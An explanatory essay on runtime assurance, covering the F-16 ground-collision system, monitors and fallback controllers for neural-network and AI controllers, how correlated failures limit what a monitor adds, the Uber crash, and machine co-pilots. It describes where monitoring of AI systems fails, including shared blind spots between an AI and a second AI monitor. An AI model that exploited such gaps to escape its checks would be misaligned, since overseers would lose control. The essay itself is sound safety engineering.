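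In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

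The system works in five steps:

1. The primary controller flies the aircraft. Here it was the student.
2. A monitor tracks the aircraft's position and movement, and repeatedly calculates where it would go if a recovery began now.
3. A switching rule compares that path with the terrain. As long as the path stays clear by a set margin, the monitor does nothing.
4. When the margin is about to run out, the fallback controller takes over. It rolls the wings level and pulls up.
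5. Once the aircraft is safe, the primary controller can have control back.

The calculation in step 2 matters because an aircraft can be doomed while it is still high above the ground. Suppose it is descending at *v* = 900 feet per second, needs *t* = 1 second to roll level, and can then reduce its rate of descent by *a* = 130 feet per second every second. The height it loses before levelling out is

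*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 900 + 3,115, or about 4,000 feet.

With a margin of 500 feet, the fallback has to take over at 4,500 feet above the ground. At 3,500 feet the aircraft is still flying, but this manoeuvre can no longer save it. A rule that triggered the fallback only below 1,000 feet would therefore act too late.

Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) says the controller it monitors can be a "black box", either a person or a neural network. Engineers could therefore certify the monitor and the fallback by conventional methods and let a neural network fly the aircraft unless the fallback takes over. The paper calls this the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can update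 the network without verifying the monitor again. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a monitor.

The fallback can be a simpler controller rather than an emergency manoeuvre. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021). But the fallback must always remain possible. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates an aircraft that plans its landing so that it can always break off and fly into open space. If it looked for an escape route only after its vision failed, there might no longer be one.

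ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first version of its runtime assurance standard, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 version covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes how to use a monitor and a simpler backup to keep a "complex function", one too complex to verify in the usual way, within safe limits. Rivera and Dietrich give the example of a camera system that can't confirm that a patch of ground is safe to land on. A backup system then uses instruments and navigation aids to land at a known helipad or runway. Designers can use F3269 to build such a system, but the aviation authority still has to decide whether a particular one is good enough.

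Researchers have since applied the idea to learned controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. Runtime assurance prevents collisions, and a human safety pilot can take control at any time. In some tests, a scripted controller replaces the network so that engineers can test the monitor separately. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system on an experimental F-16 that adjusts unsafe commands instead of handing over to another controller.

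### How much safety a monitor adds

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 100 demands, and its monitor misses one such error in 100. If their failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as fog that blinds both. That cause makes both fail together once in 1,000 demands. Their remaining failures, nine in 1,000 for each, coincide about once in 12,000 demands. In total, both fail together about once in 900 demands (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108).

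| Share of failures with a common cause | Dangerous error gets through |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 demands |
| 1 per cent | Once in about 5,000 |
| 10 per cent | Once in about 900 |
| 50 per cent | Once in about 200 |
| All | Once in 100 |

Shared failures limit how much a monitor can help, as they do with a human checker. In the 10 per cent case, a monitor that had no other failures would still let through one dangerous error in 1,000 demands.

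This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a second AI as the monitor. Two networks trained on similar data may tend to fail in the same situations, as language models from different companies already do. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that two different systems are usually more reliable than one, but see no practical way to prove that the two fail independently. Testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to show directly that both fail together less than once in 100 million demands, and the monitor was added to avoid testing on that scale.

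The same difficulty arises when a person and an AI check each other. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) considers a laboratory where a researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI notices 70 per cent. Multiplying their miss rates gives a combined miss rate of 6 per cent, so Radpour argues that even a mediocre AI can make a laboratory much safer. Radpour also calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but the 6 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent. If the AI misses everything the researcher misses, together they still miss 20 per cent. If the researcher stops looking and relies on the AI, they miss 30 per cent, more than the researcher would have missed alone.

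A simple monitor avoids much of this problem. Alves and colleagues cite a mathematical result that instead uses the probability that the monitor contains any relevant fault. If the AI fails once in 100 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 10,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a monitor without faults catches every dangerous error, including those in the situations that are hardest for the AI. Nobody could be 99 per cent confident that a second neural network had no faults, so the result helps only with monitors simple enough to examine thoroughly. The 1 per cent figure is also an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

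A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will interrupt the AI about every 17 minutes. In a car, that could mean braking hard on an empty road.

Bloomfield and Rushby find a use for a second AI as a layer between the first one and the simple monitor. Nuclear plants have three layers. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest evidence, but the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. In a car, the main AI might decide that an object ahead is a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The simple monitor can't identify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A second, more cautious AI could change lanes before that happened. It would receive little or no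 credit for preventing accidents, but it would make the monitor's hard braking rare enough to tolerate.

### When the monitor cannot recognise danger

Auto GCAS needs only the aircraft's movement and a map of the terrain to detect danger, but a car's monitor has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to interpret the data from a car's sensors. The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never established where she was heading. A monitor that relied on the same software would have had the same trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensor data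 particularly poor. Better methods are now in use, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't know how anyone could provide strong evidence that those methods work.

A monitor without AI can still detect something solid ahead and brake, but this prevents only some accidents. American researchers sort crashes into 37 types, and tests found automatic brakes ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. Such a monitor also would not have stopped a Waymo car from passing a school bus, because the road ahead was clear. It would have needed to recognise the bus to apply the traffic rule that the car broke.

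For other jobs, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitors where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Part of renewing a prescription fits this description. Ordinary software can check the dose and look up known interactions with the patient's other drugs, but it can't tell whether a new cough is a side effect. A monitor for the whole job would need much of a doctor's knowledge, so it would be about as hard to certify as the program it monitors.

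### What a machine crew member would have to do

Alves and colleagues examined what would happen if a machine replaced one of an airliner's two pilots. Rushby worked on that report, so it does not independently support his later work with Bloomfield.

Besides flying the aircraft, the machine would have to offer second opinions, as pilots do for each other. It would have to question a doubtful command, explain its reasons and make clear who was flying. It would also have to deal with a human pilot who had learned a different version of a procedure. The hardest case is a pilot who is wrong but certain of being right. In 1978 an Air India captain misread his aircraft's attitude and crashed into the sea, although another crew member tried to correct him. The machine would have to change such a pilot's mind within seconds, and Alves and colleagues think only simulation, experiments and experience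 could show whether it can.

A monitor would check both the machine and the human pilot against a model of "safe flight". The model's rules could be much simpler than the rules for flying the aircraft. For example, a crew may have complicated reasons for when they raise the landing gear, but the model might only require the gear to be up above 5,000 feet, except in an emergency. International bodies or safety authorities could maintain a common model for all aircraft. A human pilot could override an alarm and record their disagreement, and engineers would study these cases later.

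The machine would also have to notice when the human pilot or the aircraft did not respond as expected. If it asked the pilot to lower the landing gear and three green lights did not appear, it could repeat the request, look for a fault, lower the gear itself or abandon the landing.

Today's autopilots disconnect when they lose too much information, on the assumption that the pilots can take over. That assumption isn't safe for a machine that replaces one of the pilots, because the remaining pilot may be dealing with a fire or may have lost track of the flight while the machine handled much of the mental work.

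Alves and colleagues therefore want the machine to "never give up", even when no known action is safe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft, and everyone aboard died. A machine could have kept the nose angle and engine power steady, as the procedure advised, and estimated the speed from satellite data. That would probably have been better than what happened, but nobody could have certified it as safe, because at that height an aircraft without airspeed data can easily fly too slowly or too fast.

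Runtime assurance can't solve this problem, because the monitor would detect the danger but have no verified fallback to switch to. Many human jobs include moments without such a fallback. A surgeon can't stop halfway through an operation, and a car that stops may block an ambulance.

Alves and colleagues propose looser certification requirements for these emergencies. Air traffic controllers would treat the aircraft as if its pilot had declared an emergency, and the machine would try to land as soon as possible. They warn that developers might label difficult cases as emergencies to avoid the normal requirements, so an authority would have to decide beforehand which situations count. They also warn that the machine might enter its emergency mode when nothing was wrong, which the safe-flight monitor could help prevent. For machines in unpredictable surroundings, they mention licensing and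 massive testing as possible alternatives to a conventional safety argument, but prefer to keep the argument and show its gaps.

### Error tables for machines

Analysts could try to write tables of AI error rates like those they use for people. They would start with a basic rate for each task and multiply it by a factor for each condition, such as glare or a dirty lens, as SPAR-H does for stress and lack of time.

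The tables of human error are based on decades of data and remain usable because people change slowly. Reactor operators in 2026 forget steps much as operators did in 1980, but a company may replace a driving program after a few weeks.

Programs produce test data much faster than people do. To measure an error rate of about one in 1,000 to within 20 per cent, testers need to observe roughly 100 errors, which takes about 100,000 demands. Measuring the rate in ten conditions would take a million demands, which a simulator might run in days. The results would be useful if the program made the same errors in the simulator as on the road, and testers would have to check this again after a major update.

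Multiplying error rates to account for conditions may also work less well for machines. Stress and poor displays usually make people more likely to err in ways that analysts roughly understand. Alves and colleagues mention that changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a birdcage. A multiplier for lighting or weather would not predict that error.

Inaccurate tables could still help engineers compare designs, as they do when the operators are people. If a program misses three times as many pedestrians with a low camera as with a high one, the designer should move the camera up.
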